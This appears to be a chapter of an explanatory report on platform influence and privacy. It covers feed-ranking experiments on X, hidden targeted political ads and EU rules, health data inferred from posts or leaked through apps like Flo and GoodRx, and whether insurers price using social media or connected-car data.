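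A recommender system can influence far more people than an advertiser can, and it does so all year. The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram changed how much political content people saw, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other researchers dispute how much that result proves.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching off a ranked feed might not undo its effects. They ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. Users could then choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one that also added posts from strangers. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of the two for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. The table shows how each switch changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with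 similar people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column were statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column were. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news outlets. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching the ranking off. This could explain why experiments that only remove a ranked feed find no effect.

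Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side, and the researchers did not measure votes. The people whose views changed came from the 24% who had not been using the default feed, and they may differ from other users. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from profiling. X may have shown more conservative posts to all users, whatever their profiles, and an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured the right in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it.

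In another independent experiment on X, published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change the order of posts. Moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed changed how users felt about that party. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the order of posts has some political effect. Someone can reasonably doubt that psychological profiles win elections and still worry about what a platform's owner could do with the feed.

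### Messages that other voters don't see

A targeted advert appears only to the people the advertiser and the platform selected, whereas a voter who sees a poster knows that the neighbours can see it too. A party could show one voter, Marta, an advert promising to protect mountain paths, and show a local builder one promising quicker permission to build on the same hillside. Each advert looks like ordinary campaigning. Marta could discover the contradiction only by comparing her screen with the builder's, and she has no reason to do so. Rivals and journalists who might have pointed it out may never see both adverts.

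Users find it even harder to notice adverts they are not shown. In Kim and colleagues' data, people who saw ordinary political adverts were more likely to vote. Someone who receives only adverts that discourage voting cannot tell that other people are receiving adverts that encourage it.

Telling voters that they are being targeted may not be enough to protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which a pop-up warned readers that a political advert might match their personality, but the matched adverts were still more persuasive. Outsiders have a better chance of catching a biased chatbot, because auditors can ask it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes in the answers, as Velez and colleagues point out.

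### What the EU's political advertising rules changed

Since October 10, 2025, campaigns in the European Union may use personal data to target online political adverts only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Kogan's data on quiz-takers' friends would not have met these conditions, because the friends neither gave him the data nor agreed to its use. Campaigns also may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, and political adverts must carry a label identifying who paid for them.

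Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than adapt their systems, calling the rules unworkable or too uncertain. Meta also stopped selling adverts on social issues. European voters should therefore see far fewer targeted political adverts on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, although some advertisers will try to evade the bans. Charities and small parties lost a cheap way to reach people, while well-known politicians can still rely on their followers. The regulation does not control how platforms rank unpaid posts, so the X experiment could produce the same result if it were repeated in Europe today.

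## What do platforms learn about users' health, and where does it go?

When Marta asked Meta's AI assistant about her sore knee, she told the company about it. Platforms can also learn about illnesses that users never mention to them, either by inferring a condition from what someone posts and watches or by receiving information from a clinic, pharmacy or app they have used. An inference may be wrong, but an app usually passes on what the person has just typed.

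### Illness in ordinary posts

*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a model could recognise 21 groups of medical conditions from patients' Facebook posts. Adult patients of a Philadelphia hospital system agreed to share their posts and medical records. The study used the 999 who had written at least 500 words, about 20 million words in total from 2009 to 2015. Software sorted these words into 200 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and picked the 500 words and word pairs most closely linked to each diagnosis. The model learned to recognise the conditions from how much each patient used these topics, words and word pairs, and the researchers tested it on patients left out of the training.

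The model predicted all 21 conditions better than chance. For 10 of them, posts alone were more predictive than age, sex and race combined. The table uses the same ranking measure as the 2013 study of Facebook likes, on which 50% is chance.

| Condition | Patients who had it | How often the model ranked a patient with the condition above one without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 79% |
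| Diabetes | 49 | 74% |
| Anxiety | 122 | 66% |
| Depression | 149 | 64% |
| Psychoses | 73 | 58% |

The diabetes result is impressive because body-mass index, which doctors routinely measure, reached only 64% in the same patients. The result for psychoses is poor, even though the abstract lists them among the conditions that posts were "particularly effective" at predicting. Posts did add something there, but only because age, sex and race were even worse predictors.

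Even 74% leaves many false positives. If the scores of patients with and without diabetes follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the 49 diabetics would also flag about 170 of the other 950 patients, so only about one flagged patient in eight would have diabetes.

Some clues were obvious, such as "drunk" and "bottle" for alcohol abuse, but others were not. The quarter of patients who most often used words like "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used them least. That figure is very uncertain, ranging from about 3 to infinity, because so few patients had diabetes. Merchant and colleagues suspect that the link may be specific to their patients. Still, few people who post a prayer for a relative would expect it to be used as evidence that they have diabetes.

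### Do the models work on other people?

Of the 999 patients, 76% were women, 71% were Black, and 70% were 30 or younger. All had sought care at one hospital system and agreed to share their posts. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Using Social Media Data*, which used posts to estimate people's ten-year risk of heart disease, has much the same limits and also left out anyone who wrote fewer than 200 words. Facebook's users are far more varied than the people in either study.

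The timing of the posts also matters. Merchant and colleagues used each patient's whole posting history, so their model could learn from people discussing illnesses they already knew they had. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used only posts from before a doctor first recorded depression, and their model still ranked pairs of patients correctly 69% of the time. In *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, a model distinguished the month before a hospital admission from other months with a score of 70%, and the month before an emergency visit with a score of 64%. Anxious and depressed language increased before both. Posts can therefore show signs of a health problem before the medical record does, though not very reliably.

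Models that infer mental health from posts may fail on groups that researchers have studied less. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) found that frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among white Americans but not Black Americans. A model trained only on Black participants' posts still did badly on Black participants, so collecting more varied data may not be enough. *Machine Learning Approaches for Depression Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 studies and found that most relied on Twitter and on posts in English. Accuracy figures from such studies are a poor guide to how a model would do on, for example, an older Portuguese speaker who rarely posts.

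### One woman's first minute on Flo

The best-documented case of a health app sending data to a platform is Flo, a period tracker that promised to keep users' information confidential. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) summarises evidence from a July 2025 trial, and the account below follows it. Serge Egelman, a Berkeley computer science researcher and expert witness for the users, had tested old versions of the app and recorded what they sent. Suppose Marta had installed Flo in 2018.

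1. The app asks how it can help. Marta taps "I want to get pregnant" and then "Next". She cannot skip the questions.
2. Flo's code turns her answer into a pair of labels, one for the question (R_CHOOSE_GOAL) and one for the reply (GOAL:GET_PREGNANT).
3. Flo's code then calls on Facebook's software development kit, ready-made code that developers build into apps. It does a similar job to the tracking pixel on a website.
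4. The kit adds identifiers for Marta's phone and sends everything to Meta's servers. This takes microseconds, and nothing appears on the screen.
5. Meta can use the identifiers to match the message to Marta's Facebook profile. The kit sends the data whether or not she has one.

The same thing happened after each question, though Meta did not receive every detail. When Flo asked a user when her last period had started, Meta learned only whether she knew the date. But Flo then used the date to calculate where she was in her cycle, and the kit sent Meta that result, for example day 16 and "after fertility window".

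Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019 and settled with the FTC in 2021. MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds* reports that the settlement required Flo to tell users what it had done and to ask permission in future.

Users also sued, and Meta was the only defendant left when the case reached the jury. On August 1, 2025, the jurors unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications without their consent. Meta had argued that there was no proof it obtained the data intentionally. This argument has some merit because Flo's programmers chose what to log, and the kit did nothing until Flo's code called it. But the judge had earlier cited evidence that Meta used the data for advertising and machine learning, and that Meta and Google tried to keep collecting it after Flo sought to remove their kits.

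The other companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry, an analytics firm, $3.5 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*. The money is for people in the United States who entered information about their periods or pregnancies between November 2016 and February 2019. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that on October 29, 2026, the judge said he would approve the deal but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%.

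Meta could owe far more. California's wiretap law allows $5,000 per violation, and Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) put the number of possible claimants at about 1.6 million. At one violation each, damages would total $8 billion. Grande's *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (2025) reported that Meta was preparing to appeal in September 2025. According to the 2026 settlement notice, users would hear later about any money from Meta.

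Users can claim the $5,000 without proving that they lost anything, because the law treats the secret recording itself as the injury. The women who represented the class testified that the information was highly private, and Meta dismissed their embarrassment as "conclusory". The trial produced detailed evidence of how the data reached Meta, but it did not need to establish what happened to anyone as a result.

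### Sending customer lists to Facebook

Flo passed on its users' answers as they typed them. According to a complaint the FTC filed in February 2023, GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, went further. In August 2019 it compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook, which matched them to profiles. GoodRx then targeted these people with health adverts. More than 55 million people had used GoodRx's site or apps since 2017, though the lists covered only some of them. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

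In March 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service. In 2017 and 2018 the company uploaded the email addresses of over 7 million visitors and users to Facebook, which matched more than 4 million of them to accounts. BetterHelp also told Facebook which people had said they had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could advertise to similar people. According to the complaint, the company let a junior marketing analyst, a recent graduate with little training in protecting health information, decide what to upload. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC contacted about 800,000 customers about refunds, which works out at roughly $10 each.

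Both companies had promised privacy, so a customer who read those promises carefully would have been worse at predicting what happened than someone who distrusted the companies and hadn't read them.

### Hospitals and insurers

In 2022 four Facebook users alleged that their healthcare providers, including MedStar and Rush, had put Meta's tracking pixel on patient portals. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to order immediate changes because it was unclear "where the truth lies" (*Order denying preliminary injunction*, 2022).

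On October 30, 2026, the court allowed the lawsuit over the Meta pixel to proceed as a class action on behalf of four large groups of Facebook users, dating back to June 2018. *A class action lawsuit alleging the Meta pixel illegally collected patient data* (Richards, 2026) lists what the users say Meta received, including clicks to book appointments, details of their doctors and conditions, and communications about prescription drugs. They also say that the pixel's default settings sent such information for most of that time. Meta replies that healthcare providers control how they install and configure the tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026). The ruling decides only that the users' claims are similar enough to try together, which Meta had disputed, as Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In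 Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* notes.

Gibson Dunn (2026), Meta's law firm, announced that another judge of the same court refused in March to allow a class action over pixels on tax-filing websites. The firm stressed that Meta's terms forbid websites from sending sensitive information.

Other cases target the healthcare companies themselves. In July 2026, a California appeals court ruled that a class action was warranted over the hospital group Adventist Health's alleged use of Meta's and Google's trackers (Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software*, 2026). In June, a judge let a similar claim proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts (Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, 2026).

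Insurers have also sent data to advertising companies. Blue Shield of California told 4.7 million members in April 2025 that its website's analytics software had shared their data with Google's advertising service from April 2021 to January 2024. The data may have included medical claim dates, provider names and members' searches for a doctor. The insurer said Google might have used it to target adverts at those members. Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats people, reported in 2024 that trackers might have passed data on 13.4 million people to companies including Google, Microsoft and X. A member is now asking to sue Microsoft and Qualtrics, a survey software firm, on behalf of other patients (Law360's *Kaiser Member Seeks Class Cert. In Microsoft Site Tracker Suit*).

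Platforms can receive sensitive health information from public bodies. In April 2025 the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup reported that Covered California, the state's health insurance exchange, had been sending applicants' answers to LinkedIn, including whether they were pregnant, blind or taking many prescription drugs. The exchange had installed the trackers that sent this data for an advertising campaign, and it removed them. Applicants could hardly have guessed that information they gave to get insurance would go to a professional networking site.

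### Which law applies depends on who holds the data

The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most clinics and pharmacies, and companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't apply to an app that someone downloads on their own, or to a platform that infers an illness from posts. HIPAA would protect information about Marta's pregnancy in her doctor's files, but not in Flo or in Facebook's estimate of her interests.

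Flo's users tried to rely on California's own medical confidentiality law, but the judge told them during the trial that they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled. The users won against Meta under a 1960s wiretap law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*.

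The FTC covers part of the gap. It can act when a company breaks its promises, and it enforces a rule, first used against GoodRx, that requires health apps to report unauthorised disclosures. Neither power clearly stops a platform from inferring someone's health from data it collected openly. A 2023 Washington State law does cover inferred health data, but most Americans live in other states.

Even on hospital websites, it is unclear when HIPAA applies. In 2022 the US health department said the law could apply to trackers on pages that people can read without logging in. A federal judge in Texas struck down that part of the guidance in 2024, so a person reading about dialysis on a hospital's website may have less protection than one who has logged in to book it.

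The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of health data, whoever holds it, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly also count as sensitive. In 2024 it held that an online order for non-prescription medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying it for somebody else. By that reasoning, a platform's guess that Marta has diabetes should be protected whether or not she has it. The rules haven't stopped platforms from receiving such data. In 2024 Sweden's regulator fined the pharmacy chain Apoteket 37 million kronor for sending customers' data to Meta through the pixel.

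### What happened to the people?

The evidence for the consequences people fear is uneven. Targeted advertising is the best documented, since the FTC described in detail how GoodRx aimed adverts at people based on the drugs they took. But an advert for a blood pressure drug is not obviously exploitative. A health profile could also help someone sell quack cures to desperate people. This is plausible given how scam adverts reach their victims, but the GoodRx and BetterHelp cases do not show it happening.

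Prosecutors have already used health information from a platform. In Nebraska in 2022, police obtained a warrant for Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills, and the mother went to prison for two years. That evidence was messages the pair had written, not inferences about them. Prosecutors could in principle also use records like those Flo sent, which included a pregnancy label and a phone identifier, because a warrant can reach whatever a company has kept.

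Other sensitive data has already reached an employer. In 2021 a Catholic news site used commercially available app data to link a senior American priest's phone to Grindr, a gay dating app, and he resigned. The data came from the advertising trade, not a social platform's profile, and concerned his private life rather than an illness. Exposure to family takes less effort, since anyone who shares a tablet with Marta can see her adverts and draw conclusions, right or wrong.

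Some people may also avoid seeking help because they fear being tracked. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *The Dark Side of Algorithms*) surveyed 1,051 social media users in China. Those who worried more about others obtaining their personal information trusted recommended health information less and engaged with it less. Trust in this information was higher among those who thought platforms handled data responsibly. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had put off seeing a doctor, and a one-time survey cannot show that worry caused the lower trust and engagement. Ignoring health advice on social media may also be the right choice, depending on the advice.

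### Can the same inferences help?

Merchant and colleagues see social media posts as a possible screening tool, if patients agree, because people post far more often than they visit a doctor. A model that detected worsening depression a few months early could be valuable even with many false positives, as long as it led to a friendly question from a nurse rather than an advert.

In 2017 Facebook began scanning posts for signs that someone might be at risk of suicide, with staff reviewing the cases and sometimes contacting emergency services. In 2018 it said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have come to harm, or how many had a frightening visit from the police for no reason. Facebook did not use the system in the EU, where privacy law made it harder.

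A randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) on Koko, an online peer-support service, gives better evidence. Software flagged users whose messages suggested a crisis, and some of them received a short extra message addressing common reasons for not calling a helpline. Those users were 23% more likely than the other flagged users to report that they had used a crisis service. The trial shows the value of a well-written message, but it compared only flagged users, so it does not measure how many people in danger the software missed.

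## Have social media profiles raised anyone's insurance premiums?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an insurer charging someone more because of a social media profile. When American regulators asked life insurers what data their pricing and underwriting software used, none reported using online activity. The fear is still reasonable, because insurers buy personal data in bulk, a British insurer tried to price car insurance using Facebook posts, and American drivers have reported paying more after their cars shared their driving data.

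### How a profile could change a premium

Insurers make two decisions about a customer. Underwriting is the decision whether to cover the person and in which risk class. To set the price, the insurer usually multiplies a base rate by a series of rating factors, which are the characteristics it uses to calculate a premium:

premium = base rate × factor₁ × factor₂ × … × factorₙ

Suppose Marta's car insurer starts with a base rate of $1,000, then multiplies it by 1.10 for her neighbourhood and 0.90 for her clean driving record, so she pays $990. If the insurer also multiplied by 1.25 because her online activity suggested that she takes risks, she would pay about $1,238, and nothing on her bill would show that her online activity had raised the price.

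Four things would have to happen before her profile cost her that money:

1. Information about what she does on a platform gets out, as raw records, as a score, or because somebody copies her public posts.
2. An insurer obtains the information and matches it to her name.
3. The insurer uses it in underwriting or as a rating factor.
4. She pays more than she would have paid without it.

Most alarming stories about insurers and personal data show only that an insurer obtained some data.

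An insurer could profit from a score that is wrong about most of the people it flags. In the earlier invented example, a model flagged 6,500 of 100,000 users for a rare trait, and 4,900 of them did not have it. Suppose people with the trait cost an insurer $2,000 a year in claims and everyone else costs $1,000. The average cost of a flagged person is then

(1,600 × $2,000 + 4,900 × $1,000) / 6,500 ≈ $1,246

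and the average cost of an unflagged person is about $1,004. An insurer that charged each group its average cost would add about $242 to every flagged person's bill. An actuary could defend this, because the flagged group really does cost more. But three in four of the people paying the surcharge would be paying for a trait they lack.

Once one insurer found a score that worked, competition would give the others a strong reason to buy it. An insurer that ignored the score would have to charge everybody $1,020 to cover its costs. It would lose unflagged customers to the rival charging $1,004 and attract the flagged ones, who cost more than they pay.

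### What insurers told regulators

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members regulate insurance in each American state, has surveyed car, home, life and health insurers about AI. States required large insurers to take part, using their legal power to examine companies, though many skipped individual questions.

The most direct evidence comes from the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. In May 2023, fourteen states sent the survey to 179 life insurers, and 94 replied that they used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. The regulators grouped web searches, online purchases and social media activity together as "online media". The table shows how many insurers used each kind of data in their AI models.

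| Kind of data | Pricing and underwriting | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 41 of 48 | 7 of 92 |
| Demographic | 24 of 48 | 42 of 92 |
| Driving behaviour | 21 of 48 | 5 of 92 |
| Insurance score based on credit history | 20 of 48 | 0 of 92 |
| Public records | 15 of 47 | 16 of 92 |
| Online media | 0 of 48 | 19 of 93 |

None of the 48 used online media to price or underwrite, while 19 of 93 used it for marketing. Their marketing data came from suppliers including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok. Life insurers therefore seem to use platforms much as Marta's tent shop does, to find customers. They have better information for setting prices, because applicants usually let them see medical and prescription records. Guessing from an applicant's posts that they have diabetes would add little.

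The regulators' figures on health insurance seem to conflict. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, summarised answers from 93 insurers. He gives a figure of 37% for AI in production in "Product Pricing and Plan Design", but also reports that no company had put AI into production to calculate rating factors. Most were still researching the idea.

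The most likely explanation is that the 37% covers everything in that area, including the design of insurance plans, while the zero covers only the calculation of rating factors. Humphreys describes the percentages as shares of the models in use, but those for the ten areas add up to 568%, so they are more likely shares of insurers. He does not reconcile the two results, and one of them may be wrong.

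Neither figure is evidence that insurers set premiums using social media data. Health insurers were mostly interested in calculating factors from claims history and cost trends. Between one and four insurers, depending on the type of plan, were using AI or considering it for "social determinants of health", such as income and housing, where brokers' lifestyle data would most likely be used.

Car and home insurers gave similar answers. Hilton reports in *NAIC survey* that the 193 car insurers in an earlier survey said they were avoiding controversial kinds of data tracking. Gaffney (2023) reports in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* that 68 of 194 home insurers used advanced AI to set rates, relying mainly on demographic data, location, past losses and "consumer or other type of score". Gaffney suggests that insurers may use few advanced models for pricing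 because states require them to be open about how they set rates.

In Gaffney's survey, 24 home insurers reported using "social network data" to detect fraud. He does not define the phrase, which could mean Facebook posts or a map of which claimants, builders and lawyers have dealt with one another.

Social media posts may have cost an insured person money, though not through a higher premium. In 2009 Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian on long-term sick leave for depression, said that the insurer Manulife had stopped her benefits after finding Facebook photographs of her enjoying herself at a party and on holiday. Manulife said it would not end a valid claim solely because of what it found on such sites.

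### What the surveys could have missed

Insurers answered these questions about themselves, and NAIC keeps each company's answers confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what the company does. Insurers had less reason than usual to lie on the life survey, though, because the states running it agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company had broken the law.

The bigger problem is that the regulators' life survey covered only AI and excluded simple scorecards and tables that assign points to applicants. It would also have missed an underwriter who looked up an applicant on Facebook and disliked what was there.

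An insurer could also use online data without knowing it, through a score bought from another company. Six of the 48 life insurers used some kind of non-credit score in pricing or underwriting. An insurer that buys such a score might honestly answer that it uses no online media, even if the seller built the score partly from web searches. There is no evidence that any of the six insurers' scores contained such data, but the survey could not rule it out.

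The life insurers' answers also date from mid-2023, when using a language model to read an applicant's posts was still a new idea. Doing so is now cheap, and the NAIC has not asked life insurers the same question in any later survey.

### Attempts and warnings

The nearest thing to a premium based on social media was Firstcarquote, a product for new drivers that the British insurer Admiral planned to offer in November 2016. It failed on its launch day. The software would look for personality traits in drivers' Facebook posts, according to Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes?* (2018). Drivers would take part voluntarily, and the software would ignore photographs. According to Auto Express' *Plan to base car insurance costs on Facebook posts hits the rocks*, Admiral would, for example, treat arranging to meet friends at a set time and place as a sign of responsibility.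 Admiral estimated that drivers could save up to 15%, or about £316 on the average first-time owner's premium of £2,106.

Facebook blocked Admiral's discount tool. IBTimes UK's *Facebook blocks 'shambolic and intrusive' Admiral insurance discount tool* reports that the tool broke a clause in Facebook's terms for outside developers that forbids using Facebook data to decide whether people are eligible for something. Meta's later terms mention insurance by name. But the Cambridge Analytica affair showed that people don't always obey Facebook's terms.

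As Borrell (2016), in *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts*, reported, Admiral said it would use the app only to offer discounts. That sounds harmless, but a discount for some customers can raise the price for others. Suppose 1,000 new drivers cost an insurer £2,000 each, and the insurer gives 400 of them 15% off. To cover the same total cost, the full price has to rise:

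full price = (1,000 × £2,000) / (400 × 0.85 + 600) ≈ £2,128

The other 600 drivers pay £128 more than before and know only that they did not get a discount. Some may have refused to share their posts, and others may never have had a Facebook account. Their premiums would not rise if the discount attracted enough safe drivers from other insurers to cover its cost, but those insurers would then have riskier customers on average and would probably raise their own prices.

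Two years later, ProPublica reported on the market for health scores. The data broker LexisNexis said it predicted people's medical costs from 442 personal attributes, none of them medical. It had found that people who move to a smaller home tend to have higher medical costs, and that owners of valuable homes are less likely to return to hospital soon after leaving. It said it had checked its scores against insurance claims but would not share its methods. Companies in the market also treated women who had bought plus-size clothes as at risk of depression.

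Optum, owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth, applied in 2016 for a patent on linking people's Facebook and Twitter posts to their medical and payment records. It told ProPublica that nothing had come of the application, although it said in its marketing materials that it combined medical data with social media interactions. It also denied using socioeconomic data to price health plans. Aetna, another insurer, had bought data on the hobbies of millions of people and likewise said it did not use the data in pricing.

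LexisNexis said its contracts barred insurers from using the scores to price plans, but it would not show ProPublica a contract. It cited three federal laws that it said prohibited this, then backed down when the reporter pointed out that they did not seem to apply. Milliman, a large actuarial firm, was testing whether the scores were useful for pricing. A scientist at one company told ProPublica, "I can't say it hasn't happened." The remark shows only that someone in the industry could not rule it out.

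In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Aviva, a British insurer with an American life insurance business, had tested a model based partly on consumer marketing data on 60,000 recent applicants. Aviva found it persuasive at reproducing the results of traditional underwriting. The main attraction was that buying data costs much less than a blood test. The applicants had already gone through ordinary underwriting, so the test would not have changed their premiums, but it suggests that insurers avoid lifestyle data for reasons other than a lack of usefulness.

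### Where the law limits such pricing

Marta's health insurer could not legally charge her more for diabetes, whether it learned of the illness from her doctor or from her posts. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, American insurers selling plans to individuals and small employers can vary premiums only by age, location, tobacco use and whether the plan covers a family. Of these, customers most often have a reason to hide smoking, which a profile might reveal. In many states, insurers may charge smokers up to 50% more.

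The law has gaps, and ProPublica noted that insurers selling short-term health plans may refuse people who are ill. Experts also told it that personal data could still help insurers assess risks and price certain plans. An insurer that is barred from charging sick people more can still try to avoid enrolling them. One allegedly put its enrolment office on the third floor of a building without a lift, so that only healthy people would sign up. An insurer could do the same thing much less visibly by choosing who sees its online adverts.

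Life, car and home insurance have no short national list of permitted factors, so much depends on the state. In January 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to life insurers about external data, meaning information about applicants from outside their applications and medical records. The letter mentioned models said to predict people's health from their social media activity, shopping or photographs. It put the burden of proof on insurers, although some news coverage treated it as permission to use people's posts. An insurer had to show that its data was not a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, and that there was a sound actuarial reason for treating applicants differently. It also had to give applicants the specific reasons for worse terms, and could not withhold them because a supplier's model was secret.

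New York published broader guidance in July 2024, covering pricing as well as underwriting and other kinds of insurance. These documents show that regulators took the danger seriously, but not that any insurer had used social media this way. If New York insurers follow the rules, anyone who gets worse terms because of social media should receive a notice that mentions it. No such notice appears to have become public.

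Colorado went further with a 2021 law that names "social media habits" among the kinds of external data it covers. Insurers may use such data, but not in ways that discriminate unfairly by characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. An insurer can break the law unintentionally if the data correlate with one of these characteristics and the people affected do worse than their risk justifies. For example, if a score raised one ethnic group's premiums by 15% while that group's claims cost only 5% more, the insurer would struggle to defend the difference. Since November 2023 the state has required life insurers to keep an inventory of their external data and models and to test for this kind of discrimination. In 2025 it extended its rules to car and health insurers.

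The NAIC also adopted a model bulletin that explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, and nearly 30 states had issued it by the time of the health survey. States that have adopted only the bulletin rely on general bans on unfair discrimination. In many of them, an insurer might be able to use a social media score if it could show that the score predicted claims.

### Insurers that buy people's files

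The best recent evidence of what insurers buy comes from people who requested their own data from brokers. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, encouraged Americans to do this under new state privacy laws, and The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) examined the replies from Acxiom, one of the largest brokers. Acxiom's predictions fell into more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use, body mass index, likelihood of having a mammogram and ability to pay medical bills. The files listed more than 100 buyers, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm.

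Tracey Reed, who works for a non-profit in Oregon, received 58 pages from Acxiom about her income, education, job history and spending, and said much of it was wrong. A car insurer could conceivably raise her premium because Acxiom had overestimated how much she drinks, but the file doesn't show that GEICO or State Farm used it to set a price, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did.

Acxiom sells such data for marketing and advertising, and American law gives it a strong reason to limit sales to those uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies to companies that supply information about people for decisions on credit, jobs or insurance. These companies must let people see their files and must investigate disputed entries. An insurer that charges someone more because of such a report must tell them. A broker that sells only marketing data avoids most of these duties, so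 it usually forbids its customers to use the data for insurance decisions.

The NAIC survey is consistent with this. Life insurers named Acxiom as a source of marketing data but did not list it as a supplier for pricing and underwriting, as they did LexisNexis, Milliman and TransUnion. However, that comparison covers only life insurance, and GEICO is best known for car insurance.

Marketing data can still affect what people pay. Suppose an insurer mails a $200 discount only to people whose score suggests that they would switch for it. Marta has a low score, so she doesn't get the letter. Her premium hasn't gone up, but she pays $200 more than a neighbour who got the discount and costs the insurer the same. A survey question about data in pricing models would not reveal this, and a regulator who checked only the insurer's rating factors would miss it too.

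### The drivers whose cars reported them

Insurers have received behavioural data from cars. General Motors sold many of its vehicles with OnStar, a connected service whose Smart Driver feature GM promoted as a way for people to assess their own driving. According to a complaint the FTC announced in January 2025, GM and OnStar collected drivers' precise location, sometimes every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. They sold the driving data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set rates and refuse cover. The FTC said that GM had misled customers into signing up and had not properly told them about the sales.

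The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill described individual cases in March 2024. Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt, saw his premium rise by 21% in 2022, and an insurance agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor. The report he requested was 258 pages long, and more than half of those pages listed the 640 trips that he or his wife had taken over six months, with the times, distances and any speeding or hard braking. Romeo Chicco, a Cadillac owner in Florida, said in a lawsuit that seven insurers had turned him down and that he ended up paying almost double his old premium.

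The size of the harm is uncertain even in these cases. American car insurance prices rose by about 14% on average during 2022, so Dahl's premium would probably have risen without the report. An agent said the report was a factor, but that does not show how many of the 21 percentage points came from it. Working that out would require knowing the price the same insurer would have offered him without the driving data, which no customer sees.

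| What has to happen | Driving data from GM cars | Social media profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The data get out | GM sold them to brokers | Brokers and insurers collect some posts; Meta says it does not sell users' information |
| An insurer receives data on a named person | Yes, in reports from LexisNexis and Verisk | Insurers buy lifestyle predictions, but nobody has traced these to a platform's own profile |
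| The insurer uses them to price or underwrite | Yes, according to the FTC | None of 48 life insurers reported it |
| The person pays more | Several drivers say so; the amount is uncertain | No documented case |

Part of the difference is that hard braking is fairly direct evidence of crash risk, while a liking for mountain photographs isn't. Driving data also reached insurers through companies that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers, so Dahl could demand his file and find the trips. The ProPublica reporter who requested his LexisNexis data received 182 pages but no health scores. The company told him that any scores it had calculated would have been for his insurer, and that he couldn't have them. The lack of known cases is therefore more reassuring for car insurance, where drivers have a way to find out, than for health scores.

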